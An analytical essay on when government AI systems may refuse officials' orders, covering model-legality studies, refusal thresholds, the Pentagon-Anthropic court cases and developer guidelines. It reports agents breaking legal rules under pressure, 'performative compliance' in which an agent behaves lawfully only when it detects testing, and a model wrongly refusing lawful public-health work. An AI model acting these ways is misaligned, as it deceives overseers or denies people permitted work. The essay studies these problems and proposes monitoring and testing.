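The AI also risks supplying a pretext for a decision. Under State Farm, judges may not invent a justification that the agency did not give. A language model can invent one in seconds, complete with statistics. When an official asks for reasons to support a decision already made, the AI should ask what the actual reasons were and write those up. It can suggest further arguments, but the official has to consider and adopt them before the department presents them as its own.

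### Whether the label is itself political

Whether a question is labeled "legal" or "policy" determines whether the court or the official decides it. Critics suspect that judges choose the label to suit the result. Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, observes that the Court treated deference as a bedrock principle just after withdrawing it from agencies in Loper Bright. He connects this to the Court's consistent record of reading environmental review duties narrowly. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* finds no inconsistency, because Loper Bright concerned the meaning of statutes and Seven County concerned factual judgments.

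In this case, all eight justices who took part agreed that the board did not have to study the drilling and refining. Justice Kavanaugh relied mainly on deference, though he also held that the appeals court had misread the statute. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues relied on the limits of the board's legal authority and did not need his broad account of deference. Courts can therefore reach the same result through deference or through limits on an agency's legal authority, and the choice affects how much freedom agencies have in later cases.

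But some questions are clearly legal or clearly policy, even if the border between the two is disputed. The fishing statute in Loper Bright caps observer fees at 2 or 3 per cent of the value of the catch in certain fisheries. An official who ordered a 10 per cent fee there would break the law under any theory of interpretation. Whether to put observers on 50 or 40 per cent of herring trips is just as clearly a policy choice. The lawsuit was about a question between these two, whether the government could make herring boats pay for observers at all. An AI could refuse to collect the 10 per cent fee, accept the 50 per cent target and flag the disputed charge without settling where law ends and policy begins.

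Despite this reply, the critics have a serious point about AI, which is that a model biased against a policy can present that bias as a legal doubt, perhaps without anything in its output revealing it. Agencies can test for this with pairs of orders that rest on the same clause and have equally good explanations, such as one raising a benefit to the statutory maximum and one cutting it to the minimum. The model should raise the same legal doubts about both, just as the Court in State Farm applied the same standard to removing a safety rule as to adopting one. If the model finds problems only with the cut, its developers should suspect bias against the policy.

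## How well language models judge legality

An AI that keeps to the proposed line has to find the law, notice when the law is unclear, resist pressure to break it and keep its own preferences out of the answer. Researchers have tested some of these abilities, mostly on contracts, appeals and exam questions. Many of the models tested date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, so the kinds of mistake matter more than the exact rates.

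### Models in the judge's seat

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that 31 federal judges had already taken. Each subject decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless, much as students had done. None of the prompt changes they tried made the model behave more like a judge.

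Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), asked newer models, including GPT-5, the drier question of which state's law governs a car accident. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes Posner's April 2026 lecture on these experiments. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without mistakes. But the question had a textbook answer, and the study counted any departure from it as an error, even where the doctrine leaves judges some discretion.

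Indifference to sympathy helps a model judge order (a), the lawful benefit cut, because hardship to the families doesn't make the cut illegal. But a model that reads rules too literally will make other mistakes, such as treating the "shall" in the drug statute in Heckler as a duty to prosecute every violator.

Models also seem to do worse on law that has changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got all twenty cases right on two long-settled topics but seven out of ten on a 2018 amendment and related developments. Perplexity got six of those ten right and Meta AI got five. The researchers suspect that the models rely more on old precedents than on the newer statute, but they could not inspect the models to check. Ten cases is a tiny sample, but a benefits AI that relied on a repealed provision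 might refuse an order that Congress had since made lawful.

Giving a model the right documents helps, but not always enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 88.4 per cent on multiple-choice questions from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber when it could retrieve legal texts. But judges gave a ruling it wrote 37 out of 100, finding "cardinal errors" of legal logic in a document that looked professional to non-experts. An official therefore can't judge the quality of an AI's legal objection by how fluently it reads.

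### The same question in other words

Rewording a legal question should not change the answer. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios. They phrased every question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the policy did *not* cover the loss. Models gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

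Some of this is unfair to the models. A question that asks whether you disagree that someone is not covered would confuse people too, and most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least eight versions of the question in 68 of the 138 scenarios. Its answers to the plainest version predicted what most people thought 83 per cent of the time, after the researchers had used the human answers to set the cut-off. But it was badly wrong about one scenario, in which a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

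According to Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions for *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) and found that the answers depended considerably on the wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) replies that people's answers vary too. In Choi's data, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, and a typical individual differed from it by 21 to 23.

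The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single human reader would do better, but it is less reassuring for a government, which would not let one randomly chosen person interpret a statute for every office. The same article finds that models disagree with each other much less than people do. This helps if the models are right, but it also means that a second vendor's model may repeat the first one's mistake.

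In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. The models sometimes picked a different winner when given exactly the same question again, even on their most predictable settings.

An official could exploit a model's inconsistency by resubmitting an order it has refused. If a model refuses a certain illegal order 95 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, an official who tries twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting the order through at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would differ. Either way, the order should go to a human reviewer after a refusal, and the agency should log every further attempt.

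To apply the threshold of manifest illegality, an AI must also judge whether the law is clear. *Beyond Words* (Scher 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo's judgments with eight Ninth Circuit decisions on whether a legal text was ambiguous, and the model disagreed with the court in four. Eight cases are far too few to give an error rate, and the court is not an infallible standard, since judges differ on how clear a text must be to count as unambiguous. Scher quotes the law professor Ward Farnsworth's warning that strong policy preferences easily bias such judgments. A similar bias against an order could lead an AI to overstate how clearly a statute forbids it.

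Models may also miss that a question divides experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. On points the grading rules did not cover, the examiners split between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models were at or near the majority's reading. Grading exam answers is very different from reviewing orders, but if models treat statutes the same way, an official who asks for the strongest alternative reading may not get it.

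### Illegal instructions during a task

Obeying the law when a manager wants something else is harder than answering an exam question. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) deployed twelve models as company purchasing chatbots and gave them legal rules to follow. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and news of what happened to others each caused large failures, even when the rule was written into the model's standing instructions. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not predict which models would comply.

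Stating a penalty could make things worse, because the agent weighed the fine against the gain and chose to break the rule. This behavior closely resembles that of the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about, though nobody designed the agent to act this way. The result also suggests a precaution for order (b), the instruction to stop payments that a statute requires. The agency's instructions should state the duty to pay as a duty and leave out what a lawsuit would cost.

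Other benchmarks test related problems. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests and measures how often they break European Union law while fulfilling them, though it tests only single steps. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put finishing the task ahead of copyright law. One likely reason is that developers reward agents for completing tasks whether or not the agents follow the rules, a problem that *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) calls the "Success Paradox".

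None of these experiments uses an order from a public official. A purchasing manager's demand resembles order (b) in some ways, but a model may treat a cabinet secretary with more respect or more suspicion, and the experiments don't test this. Good test results may also not hold after deployment. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully because it recognises a test, then behaves differently once oversight weakens. It recommends monitoring agents after deployment as well as testing them beforehand.

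### Law, morality and party

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to testing whether a model can keep legal and moral reasons apart. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against what seemed fair, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

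This is encouraging for the proposed line, since an agency can tell its AI to consider only legality. But the experiment did not test whether an objection a model presents as legal really comes from a moral or political preference. The model's explanation won't show whether it does. In his lecture, Posner said of AI judges that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

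When Katz and Zamir asked the models to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, the models became somewhat less rigid. A law-following AI designed to predict court rulings could therefore answer differently from one that relies on its own legal judgment.

Models from different companies also have different values where the law leaves a choice. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether five systems would recommend breaking a contract to take a better offer if damages would fully compensate the other side. Given the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 per cent of the time. Under the proposed line, these differences are harmless in advice, because the person can ignore it. They become a problem if the same preference makes a model slower to process one kind of lawful order.

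None of the experiments above changes which party's official gives an order, so they cannot test Tuccille's suspicion that people find an order illegal when the other side gives it. Posner and Saran's design would adapt well to a test of political consistency. Researchers could keep the statute, the facts and the instruction the same and change only the party of the administration, as the war crimes experiment changed only the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. They should use invented officials, because a real President's name would introduce facts from outside the case. Half the orders should be illegal, since a biased model might also accept illegal orders from the party it favours.

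Such a test would have to be large. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1 per cent of one party's lawful orders and 2 per cent of the other's. By the usual statistical formula, researchers would need about 2,300 lawful orders from each party for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A few dozen examples on a website would be weak evidence for or against such a difference.

### One illegal order in a thousand

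If illegal orders are rare, most of the orders that even an accurate model refuses are lawful. Suppose an agency gives its AI 100,000 orders a year, of which 100 are illegal and 99,900 are lawful. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds refuses 95 of the illegal orders and 4,995 of the lawful ones, or about 53 lawful orders for every illegal one.

A stricter threshold for refusal catches only 60 per cent of the illegal orders but wrongly blocks just 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones.

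| Result for 100,000 orders | Right 95% of the time | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal orders refused | 95 | 60 |
| Illegal orders carried out | 5 | 40 |
| Lawful orders refused | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Lawful orders refused per illegal order refused | about 53 | about 1.7 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | about 2% | about 38% |

The stricter threshold lets through 4,895 more lawful orders and 35 more illegal ones, or about 140 lawful orders for each illegal one. It does less harm overall unless carrying out an average illegal order is more than 140 times as bad as blocking an average lawful one. That is probably not the case for most paperwork, but it could be for an order to kill someone.

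The best threshold for refusing also depends on how common illegal orders are. Suppose a government is trying to seize power and one in ten of its 100,000 orders is illegal. The model that is right 95 per cent of the time would then refuse 9,500 illegal orders and 4,500 lawful ones. The stricter threshold would let 4,000 illegal orders through instead of 500, and would allow only about 1.3 more lawful orders for each additional illegal one. A threshold that works well in ordinary years would therefore let through too many illegal orders when stopping them mattered most. The AI can't easily tell which situation it is in, because if it judges more orders illegal, it may only have become more suspicious. Congress or an inspector general is better placed to decide when to change the threshold.

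These figures are invented, and the experiments so far are too small to provide real ones. A model would have to judge about 3,000 varied lawful orders without a mistaken refusal before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 0.1 per cent. GPT-5.2's perfect score on twenty settled cases is much weaker evidence, since a model that was wrong 14 per cent of the time would get all twenty right about once in twenty attempts. Katz and Zamir collected many more decisions, but from only six experiments, so most of the decisions repeat the same few situations.

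### Refusing and flagging

An agency can use both thresholds at once. The AI refuses the 160 or so orders that the stricter one catches, and flags those that only the looser one catches. If the looser threshold catches everything the stricter one does, that leaves 4,930 flags, 35 of them for illegal orders. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 820 hours, or five months of full-time work. A large agency could afford that, and the review could stop 35 illegal orders without blocking thousands of lawful ones.

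Only about one flag in 141 would be right, and a lawyer who has dismissed 140 in a row may not read the next one carefully. The AI should cite the statute it thinks the order breaks and put irreversible orders at the top of the list. Most flagged work can continue while the lawyer reviews it, but a denial of medicine should wait for that review.

Unstable answers can help separate the two groups. *Generative Gap Filling* points out that people can measure a model's uncertainty to decide when to distrust it. An agency could put each doubtful order to the model in several wordings and allow a refusal only if every answer agrees. Under that rule, GPT-4 would have given a firm answer in only five of the 138 insurance scenarios, so with a similar model, nearly every doubtful order would go to a person. Posner would prefer that a person decide close legal questions anyway: "I want a human to flip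 the coin so we can argue about it."

Neither threshold helps if the AI gives in to pressure and raises no objection, as the purchasing agents often did. A second model that only reviews orders, and has no task of its own to finish, might resist better, though it could miss the same illegal orders as the first. The agency also has to find out what both models miss. Random checks would rarely reveal this, because in the example only five of the 94,910 orders that raise no alarm are illegal. Inspectors could instead insert a hundred illegal orders that look like ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect, and count how many the AI refuses or flags.

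## Lawful use and vendor limits: the Pentagon and Anthropic in court

No court appears to have decided when an AI may refuse an official's order. The closest dispute is between the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even where the law might allow them. The proposed line for government AI would favour the Pentagon's position, but that line concerns how a model responds to an order, whereas Anthropic set its limits beforehand in a contract.

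### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms allowed work that Anthropic's ordinary terms restricted, including offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives as an example of lethal autonomous warfare a system that identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike itself.

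For a long time these limits did not worry the Pentagon. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. But that autumn it asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

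Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain risk label lets the government keep a supplier's technology out of sensitive systems.

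Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and within days he issued formal designations under two statutes. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, on classified systems.

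### Legality, policy or reliability

Anthropic's main argument for the limit on autonomous weapons was that current models make too many mistakes to control them and would endanger American troops and civilians. In an email to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

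The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what it may do with a weapon, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". Thayer (2026) gives the best version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that commanders face operational uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses.

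The limit on weapons involves both a technical question and a policy choice. The developer's evidence deserves attention on the technical question of how often Claude would mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. But the developer has no special claim to decide how many such mistakes to risk in order to stop a missile attack on a ship. However, if a system could not tell civilians from soldiers at all, using it to select targets would also violate the law of war. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude that use too, provided that the Pentagon measured the errors and acted on the results.

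Anthropic gave three reasons for the limit on surveillance. One was technical, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Another was legal, and in the statement that Harris and Cho quote, Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights". Amodei also told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". This third reason is about policy, because surveillance that existing law does not address may be lawful. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

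Suppose an agency legally buys the location records of ten million phones and asks an AI to work out who attended which protests. If a court would find this unconstitutional, the request resembles order (b), the instruction to stop payments that a statute requires. If it is lawful only because the law is outdated, the request is closer to order (a), the lawful benefit cut, and under the proposed line an AI could warn the official but not refuse. Anthropic's worry about outdated law is reasonable, but the proposed line leaves that kind of problem to Congress.

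A company can still decline to sell a product for a purpose it dislikes. Amodei maintained that Anthropic's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The distinction matters because officials who know about a limit in advance can plan around it or choose another supplier, which they can't do if a model stops in the middle of an operation.

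Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a private company could have decided during a battle whether the Pentagon could use a particular system. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also doesn't establish who decides what is lawful. If the Pentagon's lawyers decide, the phrase gives a supplier little protection when they are wrong. For order (c), the commander would call the strikes on Iran lawful, many members of Congress would disagree, and the contract would not specify whose judgment a planning AI should accept.

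### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. It challenged the designation under the other statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the orders of 27 February before Judge Lin in California. In March she blocked that designation and the orders while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

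On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case was pending. The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and, without answering them, compared the harm to each side. Anthropic might lose a lot of money, but suspending the designation would have forced the military to keep using an unwanted supplier during a war. The judges added that courts "do not lightly override" the Pentagon's judgments on national security, citing Trump v. Hawaii, the entry-ban case. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports, but the court had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

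Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, mostly for Anthropic. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global supply chains. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that an American company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit this definition. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required procedures, that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before acting, and that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her injunction is permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

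A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1. Section 4713 refers to "any person", not an adversary, and covers the risk that such a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him, but thought the statute addresses a supplier's actions, not its motives.

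Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the passage).

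The text supports her reading in one respect. If "manipulate" covers every deliberate change to how a product works, "maliciously" hardly restricts anything, because the government could call the same unwanted function manipulation without showing malice. The majority can reply that Congress chose "any person" in 2018, eight years after it had written "an adversary" in the other statute, and presumably meant something broader. But the majority's reading is very broad. National Law Review points out that the government could now label a software company a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

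### How much each court deferred

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains how one designation could fail and the other survive. Katsas himself accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under § 3252. But that difference does not account for the two courts' disagreement about the First Amendment, because that claim depended on the government's reasons for acting.

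Lin relied on what officials had said and done, and she thought that nobody who seriously feared sabotage would have behaved this way. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the government's whole written rationale, that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile "through the press". On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing that "we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

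The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The company had advocated AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations. She thought officials might have made a deal quietly once they had punished the company in public.

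The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin's case included the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any commercial dealings between defence contractors and Anthropic, which went much further than removing Claude from Pentagon systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion. A dispute over a contract term more plausibly explains why the Pentagon dropped a supplier than why it tried to cut that supplier off from unrelated business.

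Neither court called the dispute a political question, and both interpreted their statutes without treating Hegseth's reading as binding. They gave his assessment of the risk different degrees of deference. Lin wrote that the government "is certainly owed deference" on national security, but she checked whether the evidence supported its claims. She found that the government had abandoned its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access a deployed model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully explain. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company, and it relied mainly on Anthropic's criticism to support this.

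Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao gave Hegseth's prediction more weight. At the hearing in May, they had questioned whether the court could second-guess him at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In their ruling, they did review his decision but found "ample support" for it. Section 4713 also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" rather than accept the expense and delay of examining each use of Claude.

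The Pentagon is entitled to some deference on that prediction, since a commander has to know what a system will do in combat. But *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that courts must separate genuine national security judgments from pretextual ones. Hegseth announced the result four days before he signed the formal determination. Seventeen former national security officials called this order of events "the hallmark of pretext" in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Michael's friendly email is harder for the government to explain than the timing, which is suspicious but not conclusive because officials can reach an honest conclusion before completing the paperwork.

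On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force while the petition was pending.

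### What the rulings do not decide

These cases concern how the government buys things and what rights a supplier has when the government stops buying from it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier whose product might not work as needed. Neither court decided whether an AI may refuse an order, or whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would be legal.

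The September ruling could still affect companies that want their models to refuse illegal orders. If a developer trains a model to reject order (b), then by Katsas's reasoning that training also manipulates how the product works, even if the developer's motive is to respect the law. An agency head would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security. But a developer that wants government contracts now has a reason to build a more obedient model. Congress could remove that reason by exempting refusals of clearly illegal orders from the statute that allows the exclusion.

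### Tasks that Claude declined

The record contains few examples of Claude refusing government work. The D.C. Circuit states that built-in restrictions stopped the model "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one episode from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

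Nothing in Lin's account suggests that Claude judged those requests illegal or disagreed with the agency's policy. The model appears to have applied restrictions meant for the general public to experts with a legitimate need. Under the proposed line, this was a mistaken refusal of lawful work. The users had a sensible remedy, since they could report the problem to people who could correct it, but even a short delay could have been serious during an epidemic.

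In a second incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState, citing media reports that Anthropic put in the record, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Michael treated the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere. Lin replied that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or the model's abilities. Lin added that Michael had identified no attempt to stop the operation and that Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

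The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin found that the company could not enforce the two limits on Claude Gov by technical means, see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before approving it. The D.C. Circuit majority focused on Anthropic's training of the model before delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim about control after deployment, but the court considered training and possible future updates enough without it.

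These descriptions are compatible, because a developer may be unable to interfere with a particular mission and still have shaped, months earlier, how the model will respond to it. Testing can reveal only some refusals in advance, since nobody can try every order a commander might give. An agency should therefore ask the developer for a written list of what the model will refuse, and also test the model with realistic orders.

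### What the developers tell their models

Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's opinion both distinguish contract terms, which bind the customer, from training, which affects the model directly. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told the court that this training makes Claude balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and respect values such as privacy and political freedom.

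Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on Claude's judgment than on fixed rules. Under it, Claude should weigh the rule of law and legitimate authority among other considerations, but legality is not the only limit, since laws can fail to prevent terrible acts or change for the worse. Claude should refuse to help anyone seize or hold power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people in power act openly, and whether courts and elections can still check them. On contested political topics, Claude should by default be even-handed and keep its opinions to itself. The constitution is an uncertain guide to Claude Gov because it covers Anthropic's general models and acknowledges that some specialised ones may not fully fit it.

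The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the business or agency that deploys the model, then the user's. The model must not take illegal actions, and it must not help with war crimes or mass surveillance even when instructed to. On political questions it should present the facts objectively and not push an agenda.

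OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement just after the government broke with Anthropic, and published some of the terms. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes. It rules out domestic mass surveillance and the independent control of autonomous weapons, but defines these limits largely by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI also kept control of its own technical safeguards. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his verdict needs independent support.

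None of these documents discusses the three sample orders, so applying them to the orders takes some inference. All of them would allow order (a), the benefit cut. A model following the Model Spec would draft it because the agency's instructions are lawful. A model following Claude's constitution would normally draft it too, perhaps with a warning about hardship. But the constitution leaves room to refuse something lawful that would do extreme harm, so it does not go as far as the "never" in the proposed line.

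For order (b), the Model Spec's ban on illegal actions would apply if the AI itself runs the payment system and the statute is clear. Under the constitution, a clear breach of a statute would weigh heavily against obeying, and an attempt to hide it even more so. A benefits office contract with terms like those in OpenAI's Pentagon contract would not authorise the order, because stopping the payments is unlawful, but it might let the department's lawyers decide whether the order is lawful.

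Order (c), the unauthorised war, is the hardest to classify. The Model Spec's rule on war crimes would stop a model from planning an attack on hospital patients, but it does not settle whether Congress had to approve the war. Under Claude's constitution, the model would consider whether the President was escaping legal checks, but two careful readers could disagree about the result of applying that test to the war with Iran. Under OpenAI's agreement, planning would probably continue as long as the Pentagon maintained that the operation was lawful.

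Both companies also limit what a model may do when an order looks illegal. Under the Model Spec, it should not act as an enforcer of the law, for example by whistleblowing, and Anthropic's constitution largely rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. A model can tell the official who gave order (b) that the order looks illegal. Even if the official ignores the warning, the model should not write to an inspector general on its own initiative unless the agency has authorised it to use that channel.

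## Sorting official decisions, and whether "never" can be defended

Some official decisions recur often enough that an agency could decide in advance how its AI should treat them. The table sorts twelve of them under American federal law. The middle columns are based on the Constitution, statutes and court rulings. The last column is inference, because no court has ruled on how an AI should respond. In that column, "advise" means the AI gives its view and then does the work.

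| Decision | Who decides | Legal limit | Would a court review it? | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a state | The President alone | Almost none | Not the choice itself | Advise |
| Granting a pardon | The President | Federal crimes only, never an impeachment | Its scope, hardly ever the reasons | Comply, but refuse to help sell one |
| Vetoing a bill | The President | The whole bill, within ten days | Only the procedure | Advise |
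| Impeachment verdict | The Senate | Two-thirds of members present | No | Comply |
| Budget request | The President | A due date, often missed | In practice, no | Advise |
| Enforcement priorities | The agency's head | Statutory commands, equal protection | Rarely | Comply, but flag abandonment |
| Opening hostilities | Congress and the President disagree | Declare War Clause, War Powers Resolution | Usually not | Flag |
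| Choosing a target | The commander | The law of war | Rarely, outside a criminal trial | Flag doubts, refuse a plain war crime |
| Tariff without statutory power | Congress | A statute must authorise it | Yes, without deference | Flag, then refuse once a court has ruled |
| Withholding appropriated money | Congress | Impoundment Control Act | Sometimes | Flag, or refuse if nobody offers a legal ground |
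| Deporting someone against a court order | The court | The order itself | Yes | Refuse |
| Postponing an election | Congress or a state legislature | The date set by statute | Yes | Refuse, unless a statute allows it |

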